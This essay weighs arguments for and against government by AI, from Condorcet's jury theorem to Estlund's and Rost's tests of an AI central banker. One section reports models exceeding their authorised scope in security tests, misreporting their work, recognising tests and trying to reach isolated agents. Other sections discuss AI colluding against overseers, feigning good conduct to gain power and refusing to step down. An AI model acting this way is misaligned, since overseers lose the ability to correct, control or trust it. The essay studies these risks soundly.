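Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, begins with human weaknesses. People can keep only about seven unrelated things in mind at once, yet they try to govern a world of nearly 200 countries. They also side with their own group, let emotion overrule reason and enjoy elections as a sport. Americans have to pass a test to drive a school bus but not to become president. Bartlett adds that people already let machines control advanced aircraft and financial transactions, because machines are faster and make fewer mistakes.

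Presidents don't govern from memory alone, though, because they have files and staff. Bartlett also asks only that government be intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective, and sets aside the debate over what good government is. That debate is unsettled, whereas passengers can trust an autopilot because they already agree on where the plane is going.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger whom Forethought identifies as Matthew Adelstein, makes a more careful case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He gives three reasons: developers can aim to make an AI virtuous, whereas humans evolved through a process that had no such aim; a superintelligence would understand hard problems better; and it could respond to new technology faster than any human government. He wants an AI that reflects on morality and changes its mind,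 because nearly every past society did things that later ones found monstrous, and an AI that kept today's values would also keep the mistakes in them.

He would hand over power only once people had strong evidence that the AI wasn't scheming, that its preferences were stable and that it would go on revising its values. It should also be good at philosophy and have done well at less important work, such as running a company.

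He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity by saying that children can't vote either, and that nobody wants a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop. He also expects the future to contain vastly more digital minds than people. Human voters might ignore the suffering of those minds, as they mostly ignore that of wild animals. Readers who doubt that software can suffer will give this argument less weight, but he thinks even a small chance that it can is enough, because there would be so many digital minds. That reasoning is too permissive, since a small chance of an enormous benefit could also justify handing power to an AI that would probably govern worse than people do.

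The AI's moral judgment would also be hard to test. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether it is better than the best of them, and he expects it to hold some moral views that people don't. Kogelmann (2022) argues in *Finding the Epistocrats* that nobody can reliably identify politically competent voters. An AI is easier to test than a voter in some ways, because examiners can run it on thousands of past decisions and see what it would have done. But if it reaches a moral conclusion that every philosopher rejects, the examiners can't easily tell whether it has discovered something or malfunctioned. Once the AI had shown that it was good at philosophy, Adelstein would ask it whether its values are objectively right, but its answer would depend on the same judgment that the examiners are trying to test.

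Some critics of democracy don't want a machine to replace it. In *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelovic (2021) thinks most people know too little to make political decisions and wants AI to help move countries to a better system. But he firmly rejects letting an AI without feelings make laws.

### When voters beat the machine

The instrumentalist's obligation depends on the machine being better than the voters, and a large group of mediocre voters can be surprisingly good. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785. Suppose a city is voting on whether an old bridge will survive another winter. Each of $n$ voters, an odd number, has the same probability $p$ of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The probability that the majority is right is

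$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter is right 55% of the time, the results are:

| Who decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One voter | 55% |
| 101 voters | About 84% |
| An AI | 95% (assumed) |
| 1,001 voters | Over 99.9% |

The AI is more likely to be right than a majority vote of 101 people, but less likely than a majority vote of 1,001. With 101 voters, the right answer leads by about 10 votes on average, but chance typically shifts the lead by about 10 votes in either direction, so the wrong answer sometimes wins. With 1,001 voters, the average lead is 100 votes and chance typically shifts it by only about 32, so the wrong answer rarely wins.

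This advantage disappears if voters make the same mistakes. Suppose they are still right 55% of the time on average, but a false news story misleads them on one question in ten. Each voter is right 45% of the time on those questions and slightly over 56% of the time on the others. A group of 1,001 will then get almost all of the ordinary questions right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 90% of the time. The AI is now right more often than the group, and adding a million voters wouldn't change that. If all the voters copied the same newspaper, the group would be no more accurate than a single voter.

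Real voters share newspapers, parties and friends, so their errors are certainly correlated. But even an AI that beats them needn't decide alone. When judges make independent mistakes about a question with two equally likely answers, the most accurate rule gives each judge a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this rule, the AI deserves about as much weight as 15 voters. If it votes with that weight alongside the 101 independent voters, the group is right about 96% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. Adelstein is right that giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make Carlsen worse, but votes from people who do better than chance and make different mistakes from the AI can improve its decisions.

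All this arithmetic assumes that a correct answer exists, as it does when the question is whether the bridge will stand. If the city is deciding whether to spend its money on the bridge or on a library, it isn't clear what being right 95% of the time would mean. Someone who believes in moral truths can say that one choice is better even if nobody knows which, but for someone who doesn't, the figures apply only to the factual parts of the decision.

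### Whether diverse groups know more

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy on instrumentalist grounds. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group will usually make better decisions than a small group of the cleverest people, because its members see different parts of a problem. For example, traffic engineers studying a dangerous junction may all look at the same measurements, but a boy who walks to school might tell them that a parked van hides him from drivers every morning. Since nobody knows in advance whose experience will matter, Landemore would include everyone.

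She draws on a 2004 theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones, because the best ones think alike and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed whether the theorem supports such claims. But even its defenders can't use it against the algocrat, because it requires that no single problem-solver always finds the best answer, and a perfect ruler by definition would.

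Landemore's argument works much better against an AI that is excellent but not perfect. Such an AI could overlook the van, and the boy could correct it. But the AI could also just ask him. Her case shows why a machine ruler should listen to everybody, but it doesn't show that everybody should have a vote. Votes would still protect people from a ruler that stopped listening, but the thought experiment assumes that the algocrat would never stop.

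### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. The algocrat is the extreme case. The philosopher David Estlund coined the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better entitles someone to give orders. But he also takes the case for epistocracy seriously, and in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) he compares epistocracy with interfering in someone's life for their own good.

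Even a brilliant surgeon can't operate on a competent adult who refuses. But parents can stop a small child from running into the road, so a large enough gap in competence can limit the right to be left alone. Estlund supposes that people may also have a right not to live under laws made by others who have more power over them than they have in return, a condition he calls asymmetrical subjection. In a democracy each person is subject to everyone else, but the subjection is mutual. Children can't vote, which suggests that a large enough gap in competence can limit this right too.

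The algocrat would be far more competent than citizens, but Estlund thinks this gap is probably not enough to justify its rule. Citizens must also fall below some threshold of competence, which is why even a brilliant surgeon may not overrule a patient who understands the choice. Defenders of the algocrat would therefore have to show that voters are incompetent, not just less competent than the machine. That would be hard to show for school budgets. It might be easier for a new technology that could kill millions before a parliament understood it, so the exception could cover some decisions without justifying complete rule.

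Estlund also helps the algocrat's case by pointing out that a bad vote harms other people, while a patient who refuses surgery mostly risks their own life, so the right to vote badly is weaker than the right to live badly. He thinks this challenges every defence of democracy, including his own, which requires that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the way they are ruled. He would have to explain why their acceptance should matter more than justice, especially if many of them are mistaken. Thomas Mulligan, who defends epistocracy, adds that such a requirement would rule out democracy as well. Estlund says democrats must answer the challenge, but he doesn't claim to have done so. His distinction between expertise and authority therefore doesn't let us infer the algocrat's right to rule from its intelligence alone, but it also doesn't show that the algocrat could never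 have that right.

### Equality under a machine

Other philosophers value democracy because it treats people as equals. They argue that giving some people more power treats the rest as less wise or less important. For example, a king's subjects and their descendants have to bow to him and his heirs. Lechterman doubts that this argument works against the algocrat. It would be undeniably more intelligent than its subjects, but it wouldn't be a person living among them or enjoying privileges at their expense. Its human subjects could all be equal to one another, perhaps more so than in a democracy, where a president has far more power than a cleaner.

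Estlund's account of subjection raises a concern about a perfect machine ruler. His example is colonial officials who have power over a colony's laws without having to live under all of them. The machine ruler would have complete power over the law and nothing to fear from it. However, colonial rule was insulting largely because one group of people claimed to be better than another. Few people feel humiliated when a calculator does arithmetic better than they do, and some might find it easier to obey a machine than a neighbour.

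The answer therefore depends on what the algocrat is. If it is a tool without feelings or interests, Lechterman is probably right that its rule would create no objectionable social hierarchy, as long as no engineer secretly controlled it. If it is conscious and deserves rights, it becomes a member of society, and its supremacy looks much more like a king's. This is a problem for Adelstein, because one of his preferred routes to AI rule is to give digital minds political rights until they outnumber human voters. He can't appeal to equality on their behalf and then dismiss it when human voters appeal to it. He could reply that each human would still have an equal vote, but that would be a democracy with many new citizens, not rule by an algocrat.

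### Laws of one's own making

Lechterman finds more promise in an objection based on self-government. Even if the algocrat's laws were just and treated everyone equally, they wouldn't come from the citizens' own decisions, and people might feel alienated from their society. Better engineering wouldn't answer this objection, because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes or treating anyone as inferior.

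Slater (2025) develops a similar objection in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*. He imagines Landru, an AI named after a computer in *Star Trek*. Landru designs policies from data about what people want, and they are so good that politicians begin to copy them. Then one politician ignores its advice, with bad consequences. The outraged public votes in a referendum to have Landru make all policy from then on.

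Slater thinks the missing element is authorisation. Suppose an assistant buys office furniture without asking his employer. She can reasonably object, even if she would have chosen the same furniture. If she had told him to decide everything, he would not have wronged her, but she would still have had no part in the decision. Slater thinks this matters because autonomy means deciding what is valuable and being responsible for how one's life goes. A people can be autonomous in the same way, but only if it makes enough important decisions over time. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* makes the related point that a machine could read citizens' judgments correctly and still leave out the collective decision, for which citizens are accountable.

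The objection applies with more force to the algocrat than to Landru, because Landru follows the public's wishes and the algocrat can override them. But Estlund's work raises a problem for the idea of a self-governing people. Even if a nation were a single agent that ruled itself, its individual members would still be subject to something other than themselves. For example, a voter who loses every referendum for 40 years hasn't, in any obvious sense, written the laws she lives under.

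Taking part in politics can matter even when one person's contribution is tiny. A singer in a choir of 200 helps to make the sound, although nobody would notice if he stayed at home. Replacing the choir with a recording of a better one would improve the music, but he would no longer be singing.

Lechterman accepts that many people might give up self-government in return for much less injustice. Where corrupt officials steal the hospital budget and children die as a result, it would be strange to insist that parents put up with this for the sake of taking part in government. People who already live under a decent government have more reason to refuse the exchange. Self-government is still a reason against the algocrat, but for some peoples other reasons will outweigh it.

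Slater would let AI design policies if the public could vote on them regularly and understand the reasons for them. Not every voter would have to follow the reasoning, as long as some people could follow it and explain it to the rest. Perhaps nobody could follow a superintelligence's reasoning. The public would then be voting on whether to trust the machine, which is still a real choice but a much smaller one than judging the policies themselves.

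### A people's moral record

Donahue (2025) agrees in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy*, Gibbons discusses one of these objections, that politically knowledgeable voters may have other traits that distort their judgment. An electorate of graduates might understand economics but have little idea what it is like to be unemployed. An AI needn't belong to any such group, although the people who train it do.

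Donahue offers a different objection, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. He argues that under any epistocracy, including rule by AI, peoples as groups would lack adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals could still look after sick relatives or give money away under the algocrat, but a nation couldn't take much credit for having just laws if a machine had made them.

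Britain's campaign against the slave trade is a good test. From 1787, campaigners gathered evidence, organised sugar boycotts and collected hundreds of thousands of signatures on petitions, and in 1807 Parliament banned the trade. Britons can reasonably regard this as an achievement, though their country had profited from the trade for generations. An algocrat could have banned it in 1787, which would have deprived Britain of the achievement but saved hundreds of thousands of Africans whom British ships carried into slavery in those 20 years.

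In that case the victims' claim is stronger. If a people can develop morally only by being free to do wrong, others will be harmed while it learns. Donahue's objection is more convincing when the stakes are lower, or when the people making the decision are the ones a mistake would harm. The algocrat could also intervene only to prevent disasters. A climber on a safety rope has still climbed the mountain, so a people protected in this way might still have a moral record of its own. But the more often the algocrat intervened, the less of that record would belong to the people.

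### Whether politics is beyond calculation

All these replies accept that a machine could do the ruler's job, but the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity doubts it. In a lecture reported by ECLAC (2024), the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, he said that people have to make the decisions when data are scarce, the objective is unclear and the problem is ambiguous. Many political problems are like this. In *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, he concludes that human decision-making is inevitable in any technological environment.

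He argues that political decisions involve both uncertainty about outcomes and disagreement about goals. In 2020, for example, governments had to decide whether to close schools because of a new virus. They didn't know how much closures would slow its spread or harm children. Even with perfect forecasts, they would have had to weigh children's education against the lives of older people, and citizens disagreed about how to do that.

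People would not handle uncertainty better than a superintelligence. In the Open University of Catalonia interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, Innerarity says that machines lack common sense and need people to spell everything out. That is true of rule-based systems, such as a program that refuses a benefit claim because one box is empty. It already describes language models poorly, because they routinely guess what a vague request means, though sometimes wrongly. A superintelligence would by definition deal with missing information better than the best human minister. If the available data left the answer uncertain, neither could be sure of it.

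The claim about contested ends is harder to dismiss. If some choices about closing schools are better than others, a superintelligence might find them, and people's disagreement would be no more decisive than disagreement about how to build a bridge. If several choices are equally defensible, its intelligence gives it no special claim to choose among them. A machine, a king or a coin toss could still settle the matter, so it doesn't follow that people must decide. But the instrumentalist's argument no longer supports the machine, because none of these choices would produce better results than the others. People could then let AI rule out the bad options and choose among the rest themselves.

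Many political questions probably mix parts that have a best answer with parts that don't, and people disagree about which are which. Someone would have to decide whether a question about schools has a best answer before knowing whether to leave it to the algocrat. If the algocrat also makes that decision, it controls how much of politics is left to people.

### Voting to end democracy

The simplest way to give the algocrat legitimacy would be to let people vote for it, which would authorise it to rule as an election authorises a president. Estlund mentions an old puzzle about whether democracy is still required if voters would decide against it. French voters faced a version of this question in 1852, when they approved the restoration of the empire by about 7.8 million votes to 250,000. Louis-Napoléon had seized power the year before and suppressed much of the opposition, so the result is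 poor evidence of free consent, but a people could make such a choice freely.

Even a fair referendum to install the algocrat permanently might not bind the people who voted against it. The losers of an ordinary election accept the result partly because they keep an equal say in the next one, which this referendum would take away. Suppose each person has the right that Estlund considers, not to be subject to a power they don't share. If 60% voted yes, they could give up their own right but not that of the other 40%. Defenders of the vote could reply that majorities also impose wars and prison sentences on people who disagree, but those people can try to change the majority's mind.

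Later generations wouldn't even have had a vote. Fifty years after a referendum open to everyone aged 18 or over, only people aged 68 or over could have taken part in it. The French declaration of rights of 1793 said that one generation cannot subject future ones to its laws. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but most include a way to amend them. Germany's constitution also prohibits any amendment that would abolish democracy, which limits each generation so that the next can still choose.

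Mill argued that a person can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. A vote to install the algocrat permanently has the same fault, even if its rule would be nothing like slavery. Consent can make a ruler legitimate for the people who give it, as long as they can withdraw it, but it does little for someone born 30 years later who never had the chance to give or withdraw consent.

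Adelstein objects that keeping power in human hands can be irreversible too, since people have preserved terrible institutions for centuries. Waiting does have risks, but people who wait can still install the algocrat next year, and once they install it they may be unable to go back. Adelstein partly accepts this and thinks an early handover should include a legal process for taking back control.

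Slater considers a regular vote on whether to keep Landru and mentions an interval of 50 years, but doesn't say how often would be enough. Someone who was 17 at the first vote would be 67 at the second. A vote every five or ten years would give each generation a say, but it would be little use if people had forgotten how to govern, as *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns. They would have to keep practising when human judgment seemed least necessary. A country might need ministers to run a few departments themselves, less well than the algocrat could, so that somebody would still know how.

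The algocrat would also have to leave when it lost the vote. Suppose it was sure that its human successors would start a war. If it governed by its own judgment of justice, it might conclude that it had a duty to stay. If it always left when voters told it to, it would be putting their decision above its own judgment on the most important question, and it would no longer be quite the ruler that Lechterman describes.

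## A superintelligence with a limited mandate

Surveys suggest that few people want an AI to decide everything, but many countries already let unelected experts make binding decisions in a single field. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Ministers can't cut rates to please borrowers before an election and let inflation rise afterwards. A government could give a superintelligence the same job and target, and leave all other decisions to people.

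Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines limited authority of this kind. In his scenario, a constitution confines the AI to one domain, such as monitoring treaty compliance, and lower levels of government keep all their other powers. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, which lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds don't come from a rogue AI. The paper is a preprint, and its verdicts are the judgment of its sole author, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI.

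Interest rates are an easier case than most of Rost's, because anyone can look up the inflation figures.

### The assumption of comparable minds

Rost's central claim is that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rulers may know far more, but the ruled can follow their thinking with enough effort. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, for example, but a diligent reader can follow it because reader and judge reason in broadly the same way. Theorists never had to defend the assumption because it had always been true.

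Young children can't assess the decisions of the adults they live under, but other adults can. If a trustee manages a child's inheritance badly, a court can step in. Rost thinks theories that compare the state to a trustee leave the most room for an AI authority, because a beneficiary doesn't have to choose the trustee. But these theories still require somebody who can judge the trustee and remove it. Under a superintelligence, everyone would be in the child's position, with no court of other adults to oversee the trustee.

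Rost turns this concern into six tests, and treats each as a condition that any AI authority must meet:

| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | On what theory does it have a right to decide? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Fails, but technical progress might help |
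| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Institutional resilience | If it breaks down, does the rest of government keep working? | Fails, but better design might repair it |

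Rost calls the failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience "structural" because they come from the capability gap and would affect any version of the arrangement. He uses the central bank mainly to illustrate accountability, and a different institution for each of the other tests. Applying all six tests to one bank makes it easier to see what changes when a superintelligence sets interest rates.

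### Legitimacy

The American philosopher John Rawls argued that, because reasonable people disagree deeply about religion and morality, power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Officials therefore need what he called public reasons for their decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt explain that these reasons rest on common sense, widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial science. An official could justify price controls by saying that inflation reduces the value of pensions, but couldn't justify banning loans by saying that God forbids lending at interest, because people of other faiths can reasonably reject that claim.

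A central bank does fairly well on this test. Most people couldn't explain how a higher interest rate slows inflation, but the Bank of England publishes its reasoning, and economists, trade unions and journalists argue with it in public.

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a superintelligence's decision. They might lack the tools to see how the system reached it, which engineers may eventually fix. Or they might see every step and still be unable to follow the reasoning. He expects the second problem, because a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose the advantage that justified appointing it. Citizens then couldn't tell whether they could accept its reasons.

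This argument is too hasty. Finding a mathematical proof may take a genius, but lesser mathematicians can often check it line by line. A superintelligence's best ideas might likewise come with reasons that people can verify, although nobody knows a short way to check that 4% is the right interest rate. Rawls also applied his test to constitutional essentials, which don't include a quarter-point rise. Parliament could justify the delegation itself by showing that the AI had kept inflation closer to target than the committee had. That is a good public reason, and citizens could accept it without understanding any particular decision.

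The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority fits this defence. He held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. Someone picking wild mushrooms already has a reason to avoid being poisoned, so it makes sense for them to obey a guide who says to leave one alone, even if they don't know what is wrong with it. Similarly, savers and employers have reason to want steady prices, which they can't produce individually but a central bank can.

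Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI. The route works only if people can tell a good guide from a lucky or dishonest one, usually by looking at the guide's record. A superintelligence might meet Raz's condition by serving people well, but they would have no good grounds for believing that it did.

The AI's record would be hard to judge for two reasons. Its decisions would change the economy, so nobody could easily say what would have happened without them. And a system that understood its overseers well could influence the measures they used to judge it. For example, Britain's main inflation index leaves out most of the cost of owning a home, so an AI could keep the index at 2% while house prices doubled. People would notice this, since they already make the same complaint about human central bankers. But they might miss a subtler gap between the index and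 what they care about, and Rost points out that the AI may be the only one able to find it.

This is also a problem for instrumentalists, who need a way to measure results that doesn't depend on the AI. Even if they had one, they would still face Estlund's point that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to decide.

### Accountability

Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. The Bank of England publishes the minutes and votes of its Monetary Policy Committee. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. Members of Parliament can also question the governor. The government can replace committee members when their terms end.

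These arrangements were severely tested when inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and his 2024 report found that some of its key software was out of date. Ministers could not have discovered this alone, but they could rely on an outside expert to do it.

A superintelligent central banker could publish every calculation and write letters of any length, but it would still pose an extreme form of the principal-agent problem. Suppose inflation is at 6%, and the AI explains that higher interest rates would have set off a banking crisis. Parliament has no expert like Bernanke who can assess the calculations, so members can't tell whether the explanation is true and have no sound basis for deciding whether to switch the system off.

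Rost puts accountability among the failures that technical progress might fix, because better tools for reading an AI's reasoning would help. He admits this may understate the problem. Even if a tool turned the reasoning into plain English, overseers would still have to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

### Corrigibility

Researchers in AI safety call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has reasons to resist. A central bank is corrigible in the sense that it is legally subject to correction. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the British Treasury can give the Bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, and the directions lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. A governor who disagreed could resign or complain but could not resist by force.

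Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, who held almost complete power for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC to deal with a military emergency, gave up the post after 16 days. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could make his life difficult if he stayed. Four centuries later Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life.

A superintelligence would need some other reason to step down. It could want to accept correction, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI has the right goals. Engineers could try to build barriers it can't get round, but nobody has shown that this works against such a capable system. A system too weak to resist wouldn't be a superintelligence. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence could work out for itself that people cooperate better with an authority they can remove.

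### Whether current systems stay within a mandate

Current systems are far weaker, and developers already have trouble keeping them within limits. OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-5.6 models describes a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The UK AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued even though the instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes its reasoning identified an action as out of scope, but it went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

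OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these exercises, and the model may have realised they were not real. But in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of results from its own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also misreported what it had done.

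The model's improved persistence may have made this worse. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against keeping an agent within its permitted scope. The same conflict could arise in a central bank. Suppose the government cuts taxes and the AI can no longer hold inflation at 2% without causing a recession. A human governor would warn about the problem in a speech, but a more persistent agent might look for ways to get the tax cut reversed.

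OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. According to the safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new version performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that the new version showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. That casts some doubt on its good results too.

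OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to users who try to trick it into breaking its rules, though GPT-6.2 was somewhat less resistant than Astra in early tests. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during training, so it also isolates and monitors its models.

None of this settles how a superintelligence with a narrow mandate would behave. The tests involved agents with many tools, and an AI that could only publish an interest rate would have far fewer ways to exceed its authority. OpenAI also found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing the model. But to find it, OpenAI had to compare the model's actions with the model's own account of them, which overseers might be unable to do for a superintelligence.

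### Non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any moment isn't free in this sense, however kind he is. She has to stay on good terms with him and hope that he doesn't change. On Pettit's view, a state can coerce people without dominating them only if they share control over it equally.

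A central bank has considerable power to interfere in people's lives. Raising interest rates can cause thousands of people to lose their homes or jobs. People can contest the bank's decisions and legislators can change its mandate, which keeps this power from being domination, or at least limits the domination. New Zealand's parliament told its central bank in 2018 to pursue employment as well as stable prices, then removed the employment goal in 2023.

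Rost argues that the capability gap itself would give a superintelligence uncontrolled power. The usual remedies for domination, replacing the officials or rewriting their mandate, would not close that gap. Pettit's test also requires people to recognise arbitrary interference. If the AI raised rates sharply and unemployment rose, the people who lost their jobs couldn't tell whether it had sacrificed them for no good reason or saved them from something worse.

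This part of the argument assumes that superintelligence brings uncontrolled power, which isn't obviously right. If engineers could confine an AI so completely that it could only choose a rate within a range, its intelligence wouldn't give it uncontrolled power over anything else. Rost treats reliable confinement as an open technical question when he discusses corrigibility, so he should arguably also leave largely open whether such an AI would violate non-domination. He does accept that constraints able to hold at any level of capability might one day replace Pettit's requirement that people can contest decisions.

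### Subsidiarity and resilience

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level of government that can make them effectively. Under this principle, interest rates clearly belong with a central authority, because towns that share a currency can't each set their own. Limiting the authority to that one task is harder. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the Bank of England began buying government bonds to support the economy, and its bond holdings eventually reached £895 billion.

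A superintelligence that set interest rates well could gain power in several ways. Parliament might be so pleased that it asked the AI to supervise the banks, and later to set the budget. Each step would have democratic approval, but Parliament might eventually have little left to decide. Or a bank might collapse on a Sunday night, and the AI might guarantee its deposits without permission. If this worked, Parliament would probably approve it afterwards. The limits of the AI's mandate are also unclear, since inflation depends on wages, housing and energy, and an AI told to control inflation would have reason to influence all of them.

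Rost thinks better design could help. A constitution could make the mandate difficult to widen, Parliament could agree emergency rules in advance, and an independent body could settle disputes over the boundary. Its rulings would have to be binding. Under European Union rules, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to them, but the European Commission, which proposes the laws, only has to reconsider. When 12 parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of support from member states' governments.

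These rules wouldn't stop citizens who wanted the AI to do more. Rost appeals here to the value of self-government, which gives citizens a reason to vote against expanding the AI's mandate. But it is less clear that they would be wronged if they knowingly voted for it.

An AI wouldn't have to be very resilient to match human central banks. In 2021 the central banks of the United States, Britain and the eurozone all expected high inflation to pass quickly and were slow to raise rates. But each could correct itself separately. A single AI that set rates everywhere could fail everywhere, and it might be hard to replace if the people who used to do the job had retired. Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another. A human committee that published the rate it would have chosen would also help, because it could take over in an emergency.

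### Why the checks fail together

In ordinary institutions, according to Rost, these tests work largely as independent checks. A governor who gives evasive answers to Parliament can still lose the job, and a bank that publishes little can still have a mandate that legislators can change. With a superintelligence, three of the tests would depend on people's ability to evaluate the AI for themselves. Legitimacy, on Rawls's view, requires them to follow its reasons, accountability requires them to assess its performance, and non-domination requires them to contest its decisions. Without that ability, they lose all three at once. Adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't help, just as ten ministries offer little protection against a mistake when they all consult the same model.

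This is the most useful idea in the paper, although Rost's evidence for it is thin. He mostly tests each existing institution against only one of his six conditions, so he can't show that an institution's failures are usually independent. Human checks can also fail together, as they did before the 2008 financial crisis, so the loss of independence may be more a matter of degree than he suggests.

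The result may also be built into the tests. If they require citizens to understand their rulers, a ruler nobody can understand will fail by definition. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. But nearly all of those institutions consist of people, which leaves open whether any superintelligence could pass. More convincingly, he accepts that the tests contain democratic commitments and says that each failure may reveal a fault in the theory as well as in the proposal. Someone who rejects those commitments can therefore read the paper as a list of what a different theory of legitimacy would have to replace.

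### Trusting experts one can't follow

A defender of the AI central banker can point out that citizens already depend on experts they don't understand. Hardly anyone can check a medicine regulator's statistics, yet most people take the medicines it approves, and it would be odd to call the regulator illegitimate because they can't check its work.

Most patients can't evaluate the regulator themselves, but they can rely on a community that includes people who can. Other statisticians can check the regulator's work, companies whose drugs it rejects will look for mistakes, and some journalists know whom to ask. The comparison therefore works for an AI that is somewhat better than human economists, because a good economist with enough time could still tell whether its advice made sense, but it stops working once no human could tell.

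### Track records and expiry dates

Parliament could ignore the AI's reasoning and judge it by the inflation figures, but this could take decades. Suppose a good system keeps inflation close to target in 80% of years and a mediocre one in 60%, and that one year's result doesn't affect the next. If Parliament renews any system that succeeds in at least four years out of five, it will keep the mediocre one about 34% of the time and dismiss the good one about 26% of the time. If it instead requires at least 15 successful years out of 20, it will still keep the mediocre one about 13% of the time and dismiss the good one about 20% of the time.

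Trials in many countries would produce evidence faster, although the results wouldn't be fully independent, because a jump in the oil price, for example, would affect all of them. A track record also covers only the conditions in which the AI built it. It would eventually reveal ordinary incompetence, but might not reveal a superintelligence that behaved well for 20 years because it expected to gain more power later.

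An expiry date helps in a different way. If the mandate ends automatically after five years, supporters of the AI have to win a vote to keep it, and a distracted parliament can't leave it in place by doing nothing. But members would still have to decide how to vote using the same inconclusive record. Success would also make it harder to refuse renewal. After 15 years of steady prices, even the possibility of the mandate lapsing could cause panic in the markets. An AI seeking renewal could even cut rates before the vote to create a boom, which is what central bank independence is meant to prevent.

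### Rival auditors

A second AI from a different developer could audit the central banker's decisions and report mistakes to Parliament. This could restore some control, because a mistake is often easier to understand once someone has pointed it out. If the auditor reported that the central banker had used the wrong wage figures, a human could check the figures.

It helps less when the systems disagree about something no human can check. Members of Parliament would hear two brilliant arguments and might choose the more persuasive one. Models from different companies also share many mistakes, and two superintelligences might find it worthwhile to cooperate against their overseers. OpenAI already tests for a modest version of this risk. In the safety tests it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated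 from.

Another approach is a chain of auditors: people check a slightly more capable AI, which checks a more capable one, and so on up to the central banker. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models. But errors accumulate along the chain. If each check works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten checks in a chain of ten work only about 60% of the time.

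### Vetoes and fixed limits

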